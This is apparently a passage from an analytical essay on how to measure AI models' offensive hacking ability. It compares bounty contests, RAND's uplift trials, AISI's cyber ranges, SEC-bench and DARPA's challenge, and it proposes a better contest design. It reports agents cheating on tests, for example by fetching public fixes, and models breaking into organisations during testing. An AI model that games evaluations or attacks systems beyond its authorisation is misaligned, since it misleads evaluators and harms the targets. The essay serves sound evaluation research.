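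XBOW later ranked first worldwide for the second quarter of 2025. Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*, then announced that the company had "decisively answered" its question about whether AI could match human hackers and would stop competing for the ranking. This was probably a sensible business decision, since customers likely pay more than bounties do. But stopping at its peak also meant that XBOW would never have to explain a later fall. Newer models have since provided much stronger evidence of AI hacking ability, so the broad claim no longer depends on XBOW's ranking.

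Publicity and secrecy affect different kinds of attack, so they don't cancel out. Of the 885 flaws found by XBOW that companies had graded over 90 days, 524 were of medium severity and only 54 were critical. Vendors are happy to publicise hundreds of ordinary flaws, but an attack that a broker would buy for $5 million is much more likely to stay secret. The public record may therefore exaggerate how reliable AI tools are at routine work while missing some of the most valuable break-ins.

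### Is silence a sign of success?

An unclaimed prize makes it less likely that somebody has already won, even if the best hackers keep quiet. People who fail also keep quiet, and there are usually many more of them.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody has secretly broken into a target. If successful attackers announce the break-in 20% of the time and unsuccessful ones never claim one, silence lowers the reader's estimate to about 8%. If successful attackers never announce it, the estimate stays at 10%. An unclaimed prize may therefore be only weak evidence that attackers failed, but it isn't evidence that one succeeded.

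The calculation changes if attackers usually publicize their failures. For example, a research team might publish 60% of its failures but announce only 30% of its successes, because it often sells them to a buyer who insists on secrecy. If a reader initially gave this team a 10% chance of having succeeded, its silence would raise that to about 16%. But to use this argument, the reader needs independent evidence of the team's past behavior and needs to know that it tried this target. Onlookers rarely know either about the anonymous entrants in an open challenge.

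Evidence from the target is far more useful than silence. Suppose investigators find an unexplained login on the company's network, and such logins turn up in 80% of successful break-ins but only 5% of other cases. The estimated probability of a successful break-in then rises from 10% to 64%, whether or not anyone has claimed the prize. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the three intrusions by reviewing its records of past test runs. Williams's secret sales came to light through a criminal case. An outsider could not have worked out what had happened in either case from the silence.

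## What controlled studies measure instead

In a controlled study, researchers decide who attempts the task and with which model. They record failures as well as successes, so the evidence doesn't depend on a winner coming forward. But they usually have to build the target themselves, and somebody has to pay for every attempt.

### RAND's trial of chatbots

The most direct test of Friedman's fear about novices is a randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave AI tools to only half of their 157 participants. Random assignment makes this comparison fairer than NeuroGrid's, where teams chose for themselves whether to use AI tools.

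Participants worked on three attack chains, each a series of linked tasks that make up a complete attack. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the most part, AI made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a chain, so chance could easily have produced the gaps between the groups. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI. Those chains show little about how much AI helps, because someone who gets a little further with a chatbot still counts as a failure.

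On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. A trial this size can't measure an 18-point gain precisely. In an invented example with 40 novices in each group, 20 finish the chain with AI and 13 without it. The gain is 17.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 39. Either a useless chatbot or one that doubled the completion rate could produce that result. Even if the true gain were 17.5 points, only a little over a third of such trials would find a statistically significant effect.

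It is even less certain that novices gained more than technical participants. With 40 people in each of the four groups, the 13-point difference between the two gains would have a margin of error of about 30 points. Aguirre and colleagues describe their evidence for a larger gain among novices as limited.

Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these results weren't statistically significant either. The comparison also leaves out everyone who failed, so random assignment doesn't fully prevent bias. If a chatbot helps some slow novices finish when they would otherwise have given up, their long times make the AI group look slower. AI could then speed up people who would have finished anyway by more than the measured ratio.

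Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and attribute it to some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue. A volunteer who gets stuck may lose interest, while a criminal expecting a large payment may keep going without encouragement. If the chatbots helped mainly by keeping volunteers motivated, the trial overstates how much they would help determined criminals, although chatbots might still turn some dabblers into attackers.

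The models' safeguards also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI, or about 39 people, had a model refuse a request, and about 16 of them needed at least three follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured roughly what an ordinary customer would get. Someone using an open-weight model with its refusals trained away would have lost less time.

### The same challenges with an agent

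In April 2026 RAND tried the same challenges with Claude Code, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The participants in the trial had eight hours. The researchers gave the agent simple instructions with no meaningful hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a process froze.

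Both results can be true because the trial and the re-test measured different things. The trial measured how much better people did when they could consult a 2025 chatbot. They still had to understand its advice, carry it out, report what had happened and notice when the chatbot was wrong. In the re-test, a newer model did nearly all of this itself.

Small differences at each step can also produce a large difference over a whole attack. If a chain has ten steps and a novice has a 70% chance of getting through each one, the novice will complete the chain about 3% of the time. If a chatbot raises the chance to 80% a step, the completion rate rises to about 11%, and a trial with 40 people in each group would probably miss the improvement. An agent with a 98% chance at each step would complete the chain 82% of the time. Real steps aren't equally hard or independent, but the arithmetic helps explain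 how chatbots could seem nearly useless for complete attacks only months before an agent completed them all.

RAND changed both the model and how it was used, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. Running a 2025 model in Claude Code or giving a new group of novices a 2026 model as a chatbot would help separate the two effects. The re-test also shows that the agent could solve every challenge, but not how often it would succeed.

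No novices took part in the re-test either. Sperisen and colleagues infer that people without hacking knowledge can now solve these challenges if they can install Claude Code. This is probably right, since the instructions were simple and a chatbot can help with the installation. But an untrained person might not realise that a process had frozen, or might believe the agent's false report of success. RAND could check by repeating the trial with novices using Claude Code.

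The researchers also saw one model use progress that another model had already made on the target. This is a realistic danger, because companies don't always clean up fully after a break-in. The earlier progress also makes the attempt weaker evidence of what the second model could have done on an untouched system.

### Novices, experts and unfamiliar code

An experiment presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026 gives some support to RAND's tentative finding that novices gain most. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues studied reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original source code. They gave 24 novices and 24 experts two programs each to analyse, and randomly chose which of the two came with help from a language model.

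Each participant therefore served as their own comparison, which makes a small study more precise. Meta had used a weaker version of this design to test its model Llama 3 405b. According to *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), 62 employees spent an hour on hacking tasks with only a search engine, then an hour on different tasks with the search engine and the model. Because everyone used the model second, practice in the first hour could have made it look more helpful than it was, and tiredness could have made it look less so. The random assignment in Basque and colleagues' experiment mostly avoids this problem.

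Participants wrote up how each program worked and how someone could get its flag. Two researchers scored the write-ups from 0 to 8, and Basque and colleagues calculated an "understanding rate" by dividing each score by the minutes spent. With a model's help, the novices' average rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute, a gain of about 98% based on the unrounded rates. Experts improved slightly, but the change wasn't statistically significant.

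Novices can double their rate without understanding twice as much. Someone who scores 2 points in 20 minutes has a rate of 0.1 points per minute. Someone who scores 6 points in 80 minutes has a lower rate, 0.075, but has learned far more about the program and would be much closer to breaking it.

Basque and colleagues also write that the novices' rate matched the experts', because they found no significant difference between the two. With only 24 people in each group, they could easily have missed a real gap. The novices already had an average of two years' experience in reverse engineering, and the researchers had looked for people who used language models for it.

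The models were best at recognising standard, well-documented algorithms. They were less reliable at spotting vulnerabilities, and their false suggestions sometimes misled the experts. Participants used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now very old, so the experiment can't show how much experts gain today. It does suggest why experts might gain less from a simple assistant, since they would already know much of what it told them.

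### A 32-step attack

AISI's range tests measure what models can do without a person's help. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gives a model up to 100 million tokens per run and counts how many steps it completes.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the whole attack in three of its ten attempts in April. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

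A cash challenge that paid only for a complete takeover would not have recorded any progress in the seven failed attempts. But AISI's average implies that Mythos Preview completed about 18 steps per failed attempt. In February 2026, the best single run by any of the seven models in AISI's earlier study had reached 22 steps. By April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps across all its attempts, which was a warning that complete attacks were becoming feasible.

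Three successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The result shows that Mythos Preview could complete this attack, but not whether it usually would.

The token limit also affects results. In the earlier study, raising it from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign that the gains were levelling off. The person running the model needed no extra technical skill to get these gains. Scores at 100 million tokens may therefore understate what an attacker who can pay for more tokens could achieve.

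Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial part, so AISI cautions that the failure doesn't show that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* similarly notes that the tests of long attacks can't distinguish a model that lacks hacking skill from one that loses track of its plan. The number of completed steps doesn't show which problem stopped the model, though a transcript may offer clues.

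The Last Ones was also an easy target. The models began with access to the network, faced no active defenders, and were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. In April, AISI said only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside. AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

### A much harder network

By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete The Last Ones, according to The Decoder. A test that the best models almost always pass can't show which of them is better, so AISI needed harder ranges. It spent five months building one, Zero Energy, which OpenAI's newest models solved in the results published on 1 December.

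*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the simulated network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The company's corporate, management and research systems are separate, and software on the machines monitors them for attacks. AISI switched off the models' safeguards and gave them a connection to the network but no login details for its Windows systems. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems, and AISI gave them no further guidance.

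| Model | Result | Median time to solve | Median cost to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | None | None |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are much stronger evidence of reliability than three in ten. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve only about 5% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's record is slightly harder to interpret, because it excludes runs that didn't finish. If a technical fault ended a run, AISI was right to leave it out, but a run that ended because the model made no progress should count as a failure.

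The table also shows that the fastest run is a poor summary of the results. According to Constantin, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost $50, while a typical successful run took about three times as long and cost more than three times as much. In a race for a cash prize, the public would hear mainly about the fastest run.

Besides using existing tools, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

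Zorz lists AISI's reservations, several of which mean the network was easier to attack than a real one. AISI turned off some Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. Running the test 12 times doesn't correct for this, because the models had the same advantages in every run.

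The lack of a security team may matter most. If a team had a 5% chance of noticing an attack in any given hour, it would notice about 24% of attacks lasting 5.3 hours, 55% of those lasting 15.4 hours, and 89% of those lasting 42.6 hours. The 5% is invented, and real detection depends more on what the attacker does than on how long the attack lasts. Still, faster models leave defenders less time to respond, even if the models' success rate on an unwatched network doesn't change.

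Other limits may make the test understate the danger. AISI noted that a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve its results.

### Tests on real software

Irregular's FrontierCyber tests use real software and hardware without planted flaws, so they are closer to a bounty or a live exploit contest than tests on simulated networks are. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or just under 10%.

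The 178 failures are useful because Irregular recorded them, but they are ambiguous for the same reason as an unclaimed prize. Nobody planted a flaw in the targets, so the model may have failed because it was weak or because the target had no flaw it could reasonably have found.

Later results can settle some of these cases. According to Irregular, GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days that Sol hadn't identified. If those flaws were present when Sol tried the same targets, Sol failed even though a way in existed. A stronger model's success can thus serve as a late positive control for a weaker model, but not on targets that neither model broke, including all those in the "Elite" class.

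### The methods side by side

The table compares typical cash challenges with the two main kinds of controlled study, using RAND's trial and AISI's ranges as examples.

| | Cash challenge | Randomised trial | Test of a model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Usually none | People randomly assigned to work without AI | Other models on the same task, but no people |
| Known number of attempts | Rarely, though a CTF lists its teams | Yes, 157 participants in RAND's trial | Yes, 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra |
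| Recorded failures | Seldom, except on a CTF scoreboard | Yes | Yes, often with partial progress |
| Model access | Whatever entrants can get, usually with safeguards | Models chosen by the researchers, with safeguards in RAND's trial | Can include unreleased models without safeguards |
| Realism | High for a live product, lower for a CTF | Prepared tasks with a time limit | Simulated networks, or real software in a laboratory |
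| Defenders | Possibly, if the target is a working business | None in RAND's trial | None in The Last Ones, automated protection in Zero Energy |
| Speed | Minutes to announce, but results may take months to emerge | Five months of testing and four more to publication for RAND | Days to run, but five months to build Zero Energy |
| Cost | The sponsor may pay only for success, while entrants bear the cost of failure | Staff, participants and models, whatever the result | A few hundred dollars a run for Zero Energy, plus the cost of building it |

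The main strength of cash challenges is realism. An agent that gets into a working company has dealt with its actual software, staff and mistakes, which no simulation fully reproduces. But when nobody wins, the sponsor often learns very little. AISI, by contrast, learned from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures that Zero Energy was hard enough to separate Sol from its successors.

Palisade's scoreboards fall between the columns, because they recorded many failures but had no random assignment.

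### Where controlled studies fall short

Studies with human participants can be out of date by the time they are published. RAND finished testing in January 2026 and published the trial on 28 May, but the participants had used models from August 2025 or earlier. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, that length would have roughly quadrupled between August 2025 and the trial's publication. Less than a month after the trial came out, RAND published the re-test in which an agent solved all of the same challenges.

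This delay is less of a problem for tests of models alone. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, and published the results less than three weeks later. But building a new range takes much longer, so the range may be too easy by the time it is ready.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run such trials in hacking, biology and other fields for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*. They found that a company may update a model during a trial, so that early and late participants use different tools. People in the comparison group can also open a chatbot on their phones. If a fifth of that group secretly used AI as effectively as the AI group did, the trial would measure a true uplift of 18 points as about 14.

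One interviewee complained that people confuse how well users perform with AI today and how well they will perform after a few years of practice. A trial in which beginners write poor prompts may measure current performance accurately, because most beginners do write poor prompts, but it would be a bad guide to later performance. Poor elicitation is therefore a different kind of problem in RAND's trial than in AISI's ranges, which are meant to show what a model can do when a competent person sets it up.

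The trials are also fairly small. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, even fewer than RAND's 157. When such a study finds no significant uplift, how reassuring that is depends on how large an effect the study could have missed.

Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests would be much more expensive, and their results would depend on how good the defenders were. They would also measure how well a model can stay hidden, which was unnecessary in The Last Ones.

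A model can also cheat by getting a flag through a fault in the test instead of breaking the intended target, in which case its score overstates its skill at the intended task. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Researchers can look for cheating in their records of each run, but an onlooker who knows only that someone won a prize usually can't. In a real theft, though, a bank suffers the same loss whether or not the attacker used the intended route.

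### Evidence for the three claims

Range tests most directly test the claim that a model can attack alone. Zero Energy is particularly relevant to OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, which partly concerns attacks on hardened targets by a model given only a general goal. Constantin reports that AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet it. The ranges can't show how often the same models would succeed against companies with alert security teams. To measure that, researchers would need defended ranges or authorised tests on real networks.

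RAND's trial makes the right comparison for testing the claim about novices, but it used old models, and the re-test with a newer agent didn't include novices. Together, they suggest that 2025 chatbots weren't enough to turn most beginners into capable attackers, and that a beginner with a 2026 agent may no longer need to be a capable attacker. RAND's challenges tested only some of the other obstacles a beginner would face, because participants didn't have to find a victim or make money from the break-in.

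These studies give the least support to the claim that models help experts. RAND's technical participants weren't elite hackers. Basque and colleagues recruited experts, but they measured how quickly people understood a program, and the models they used are now obsolete. AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker on Zero Energy.

Cost is one likely reason for this gap. In the earlier invented example, experts have a 20% chance of breaking a sandbox without a model and a 50% chance with one. A trial would need about 39 experts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If each worked alone for two weeks at Schneier's rate of $125 an hour, their time would cost $780,000 in total. The organisers would also have to find 78 people good enough to have a real chance of success, and persuade half of them to work without AI.

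## How to design a challenge that yields better evidence

Contest organisers already persuade skilled people to attack prepared targets, often for far less than $125 an hour. A well-designed contest could therefore supply some of the evidence that would be too expensive to get from a trial with 78 experts. The US defence research agency DARPA, the contest organiser Gray Swan and a research group at the University of Illinois have each worked out part of such a design.

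### Flaws planted on purpose

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025 and rewarded fully autonomous systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software. For the final, the organisers planted new flaws in real programs totalling 54 million lines of code. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven finalists' systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers hadn't planted, and patched 11. The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

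The 43 patched flaws were 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those found, although DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found.

The planted flaws served as a positive control. The more of them a system finds, the stronger the evidence when it finds no others. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a program has a real flaw, and a system then searches it and finds none. If the same system found eight of ten planted flaws in similar code, it would miss a real one about 20% of the time, so the chance that a flaw exists falls to about 17%. If it found only one of the ten, the chance falls only to 47%. Nobody can do this calculation for Belshe's wallet because there is no comparable detection rate to use.

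The calculation assumes that planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones. They are probably easier, because a real flaw has already escaped the program's developers, sometimes for years. DARPA's 86% discovery rate also combines the results of seven systems, so any one of them may have found far fewer flaws. The planted flaws did have one advantage over real ones, because DARPA's staff call them "novel", which means no model could have learned about them from its training data.

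DARPA's figure of $152 per task is easy to misread because its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts several things as a success, including a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, or an assessment of a bug report. The teams spent $359,000 on computing, including $82,000 on language models. That total comes to about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws they found, patches included. This is still cheap compared with the largest bug bounties, but it leaves out the two years people spent building the systems.

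The contest rewarded defence, and its scoring favoured fast patches. A system could prove a flaw existed by supplying an input that triggered it, without building an exploit. Exploiting a flaw can be much harder than triggering it. In *ExploitGym*, a benchmark from the Mythos Preview period, a model is given an input that triggers a known flaw and has to produce a working attack. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 120.

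Some of DARPA's less noticed rules are worth copying too. At the semifinal stage, DARPA (2024) scored entries with a public algorithm, verified the results, and required finalists who accepted prizes to release their systems. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every finalist $50,000 in model credits. Because so much material became public, *SoK* (2026) could use the teams' code and records to study why some systems did better than others, which the final scores alone don't show.

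### An uplift contest with no published results

Gray Swan and Hack The Box ran a contest that was much closer to an AI-assisted attack. According to Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* (2025), it lasted from 1 November to 14 December 2025 and offered $100,000 in cash and prizes. Entrants attacked websites, open-source software and networks of several machines, and had to demonstrate a break-in rather than find a flag. They used their own tools in some scenarios and guided a coding agent in others. Gray Swan wanted to measure uplift, so entrants had to complete a survey before the event to be eligible for a prize.

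Gray Swan also promised to publish aggregated findings, but its *Latest News* still listed none at the start of December 2026, almost a year after the contest closed. It had told entrants that it would use their "methodology and performance data", without specifying which records it would keep. Outsiders therefore don't know how many people took part, how often they succeeded or whether the agents helped. Companies abandon write-ups for many ordinary reasons, so the missing report isn't evidence that the agents failed.

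Gray Swan has published this kind of record before. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts in Gray Swan's contest on indirect prompt injection, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

Even a full set of results from Machine-in-the-Middle might not have measured uplift well. If the scenarios with agents were easier, the agents would look more useful than they were. Gray Swan also told entrants they could bring in an agent "at any point", so the better players may have used agents more. Pogorelec found this pattern in Hack The Box's 2026 contest for company teams. Gray Swan could have avoided both problems by randomly choosing, for each entrant, which scenarios came with an agent.

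### What old bounties would have paid

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt old versions of browser engines and the Linux kernel, and gave AI agents 90 minutes to trigger each of 344 flaws that people had already reported. Google had paid bounties totaling $1,540,750 for 86 of the 103 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, so the benchmark's website can add up the original rewards for the flaws a model solves.

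In SEC-bench's *Claude Code (v2.1.81) + Opus 4.6 (high)*, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 22 of the 103 cases. Those 22 were originally worth $197,000 in rewards, or 12.8% of the pool. In SEC-bench's *OpenAI Codex (v0.115.0) + GPT-5.4 (xhigh)*, GPT-5.4 solved 33, worth $486,000, or 31.5%. The later GPT-5.5 solved 49 in Lee and colleagues' tests.

The prices seem to reflect difficulty. Opus 4.6 solved 11 of the 17 flaws that had earned no bounty, but only 11 of the 86 that had. But a few large rewards dominate the total. Twelve flaws worth $55,000 each make up 43% of the pool. Without two of them, Opus 4.6's $197,000 score would have fallen by 56%, but its count of solved flaws by only 9%.

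The Opus 4.6 run cost about $1,800 in computing, about nine-tenths of which went on cases it failed. Comparing $1,800 with $197,000 exaggerates how profitable AI bug hunting is, because Google had already paid other people for these flaws. The agents were also told that a flaw existed, what type it was and which source files to examine, all of which a bounty hunter has to work out. Lee and colleagues' runs also found new flaws in V8, and Google paid them $20,000 for one.

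Using public flaws creates another problem because the answers are public too. When Lee and colleagues let agents use the internet, some opened the fix for the flaw they were supposed to find, and one downloaded the original input that triggered the flaw. The researchers reran the Linux tests offline, and GPT-5.5's score fell from 122 to 106 out of 137. They tightened other rules at the same time, so losing access to the answers may explain only part of the drop.

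Cutting off the internet doesn't remove what a model memorised in training. *Recall not reasoning*, from Endor Labs, which sells code-security tools, corrected a coding benchmark for answers that models had recalled from public fixes. The correction lowered Claude Opus 4.8's security score from 23.5% to 14.5% in one harness and from 24.7% to 20.7% in another, but raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's by a point. Nobody has published such a correction for the V8 bounty totals, so those totals are best read as what a model could do with hints and possibly some memory of the answer.

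One remedy is to count only cases that occurred after the models' training data ended. Xiao, Killian and colleagues did this for smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. They separately analyzed contracts that thieves had robbed after that cutoff and found that three models produced attacks worth $4.6 million on these contracts alone.

### Contests as near-experiments

Researchers at the University of Maryland and Carnegie Mellon have designed contests to produce data. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2019) describes three contests from 2015 and 2016 with 156 teams. Teams wrote programs to a common specification, attacked one another's programs, then repaired their own.

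Parker and colleagues call this a "quasi-controlled experiment". Everyone worked on the same problem under the same rules, but teams chose their own tools and programming languages. Programs in C or C++ were 11 times as likely to have a reported security flaw as programs in languages with stricter built-in checks. Attackers who had also built a working program found more security flaws, and specialised bug-finding tools gave no significant advantage. An organiser could compare teams with and without AI agents in the same way, though the comparison would have the same weakness as NeuroGrid if teams chose for themselves whether to use agents.

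The contests also dealt with problems that AI has since made worse. Each attacking team saw the targets in a different random order, so the first few targets didn't get all the attention. Teams could submit only a limited number of reports per target and shared the points for any flaw that other teams also found. In the first contest, an automatic check rejected 15,314 of 24,796 submissions. One full-time organiser and two part-time judges handled the rest.

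### A stronger challenge, step by step

Suppose an organiser wants to know how much a current model helps experts break out of a cloud company's sandbox. The table lists the features the challenge would need and, for each feature, the factor it raises in the chain from a capable model to a public win.

| Feature | Factor it raises | Main cost | Fault that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target and dates | Success within the rules, if the period is long enough | Building and maintaining a separate copy of the product | The copy may differ from the live service |
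| Written permission | Serious attempt | Legal work, including suppliers' consent | Criminals can use routes that the rules exclude |
| Named models with vetted access | Strong model and setup | Model credits and the provider's cooperation | Unreleased models stay out of reach |
| Paid and logged attempts | Serious attempt | Experts' time | An expert may keep back an attack worth more than the pay |
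| Comparison without AI | None, but it shows how often people win unaided | About half of the experts' time | Somebody may secretly use a chatbot |
| Planted flaws | Serious attempt, because entrants know there is something to find | Skilled work to create them | They may be easier than real flaws |
| Independent judge | Success claimed | Staff to check results and read logs | Judges make mistakes |
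| Delayed publication | Success claimed, because winners have time to report safely | A wait of up to three months | Outsiders can't check the details until then |

The company would supply two comparable systems and freeze both for six weeks. A crash would then harm no customers, and a routine update couldn't remove a flaw partway through. The organiser should test the difficulty beforehand so that scores don't bunch together. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) tests finding and patching bugs. On 5 November, its top nine models all scored between about 75% and 80%, although one cost $0.05 per test and another $5.11.

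The permission to attack should list every system in scope and mark what is off limits. Organizers could follow *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (2025), in which each participant attacked a cyber range network from a standard machine and the rules protected "no-strike" parts of the network. Standard machines make it easier to log what participants do and to detect the use of a forbidden chatbot.

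The rules would specify the exact version of each model, and its provider would confirm that the agreed safeguard settings applied to every entrant. Lee and colleagues accessed Claude through Amazon's cloud, outside Anthropic's vetting scheme, and had to use Opus 4.6 because safeguards there blocked newer Claude models. Entrants could use their own harnesses, with a separate prize for the best one, much like Palisade's elicitation bounties.

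For the first two weeks, the organiser would pay a panel of experts by the hour to work on two systems, spending a week on each. Each expert would use AI on only one system, and a random draw would decide which one and the order in which they worked on the two. It should be easier to persuade experts to give up AI for a week than for a whole contest.

This arrangement also needs fewer people. Suppose each system has six planted flaws, and experts find an average of 1.2 without a model and three with one. If the gain of 1.8 flaws has a standard deviation of 2.5 across experts, a test with about 18 experts would have an 80% chance of detecting it. Two weeks of their time would cost $180,000 at Schneier's rate, compared with $780,000 for the 78 experts. The averages and the standard deviation are invented, and part of the saving comes from testing an easier task, finding planted flaws rather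 than breaking out. Building the two systems could well cost more than the experts.

The organiser should also run agents without human help on both systems, many times, and record every failure. The 24-hour contest described in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) has shown that this is practical. Its organisers recorded all exchanges between participants and their AI assistant while autonomous agents worked on the same tasks for a separate scoreboard. A contest without autonomous agents could miss what RAND found when Sperisen and colleagues gave Claude Code the challenges that people using chatbots had failed to solve.

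There is also a precedent for testing people and agents on something more realistic than puzzles. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals In Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues tested both on a live company-style network and report that purpose-built agents could outperform 90% of the professionals.

In the last four weeks of the challenge, anyone could try to escape the sandbox, with a large prize for finding a way out that nobody had planted. Opening it to the public would help because the panel of paid experts might all overlook something that an outsider would notice. Nobody would know how hard the public tried, but the panel would already have guaranteed some serious attempts. If the prize went unclaimed, a reader could check the logs to see which models the experts used and how long they worked, instead of guessing.

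The judge should work for neither the sponsor nor a model provider, because small differences in judging can greatly change the result. Lee and colleagues scored GPT-5.5's V8 run in several ways. They credited it with 58 flaws when they accepted any crash, 18 when they also required the fixed version to run cleanly, and 49 when they checked whether each crash came from the intended flaw. In the sandbox challenge, the judge would also have to separate planted routes from real ones, and both from faults in the test.

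On closing day, the judge would announce the number of attempts, successes and failures. The judge would publish the technical details once the company had fixed any real flaws, or after 90 days at the latest. The judge should hold the data and be required in writing to publish it, so that a sponsor who dislikes the results can't withhold them.

Publishing the planted flaws would make them useless for testing later models, which might learn the answers in training. The organiser could publish the details of one system, keep the other secret, and test next year's models on the secret one. The experts' sessions would have passed through the model providers' servers, so this would work only if the providers agreed not to train on the contest's logs.
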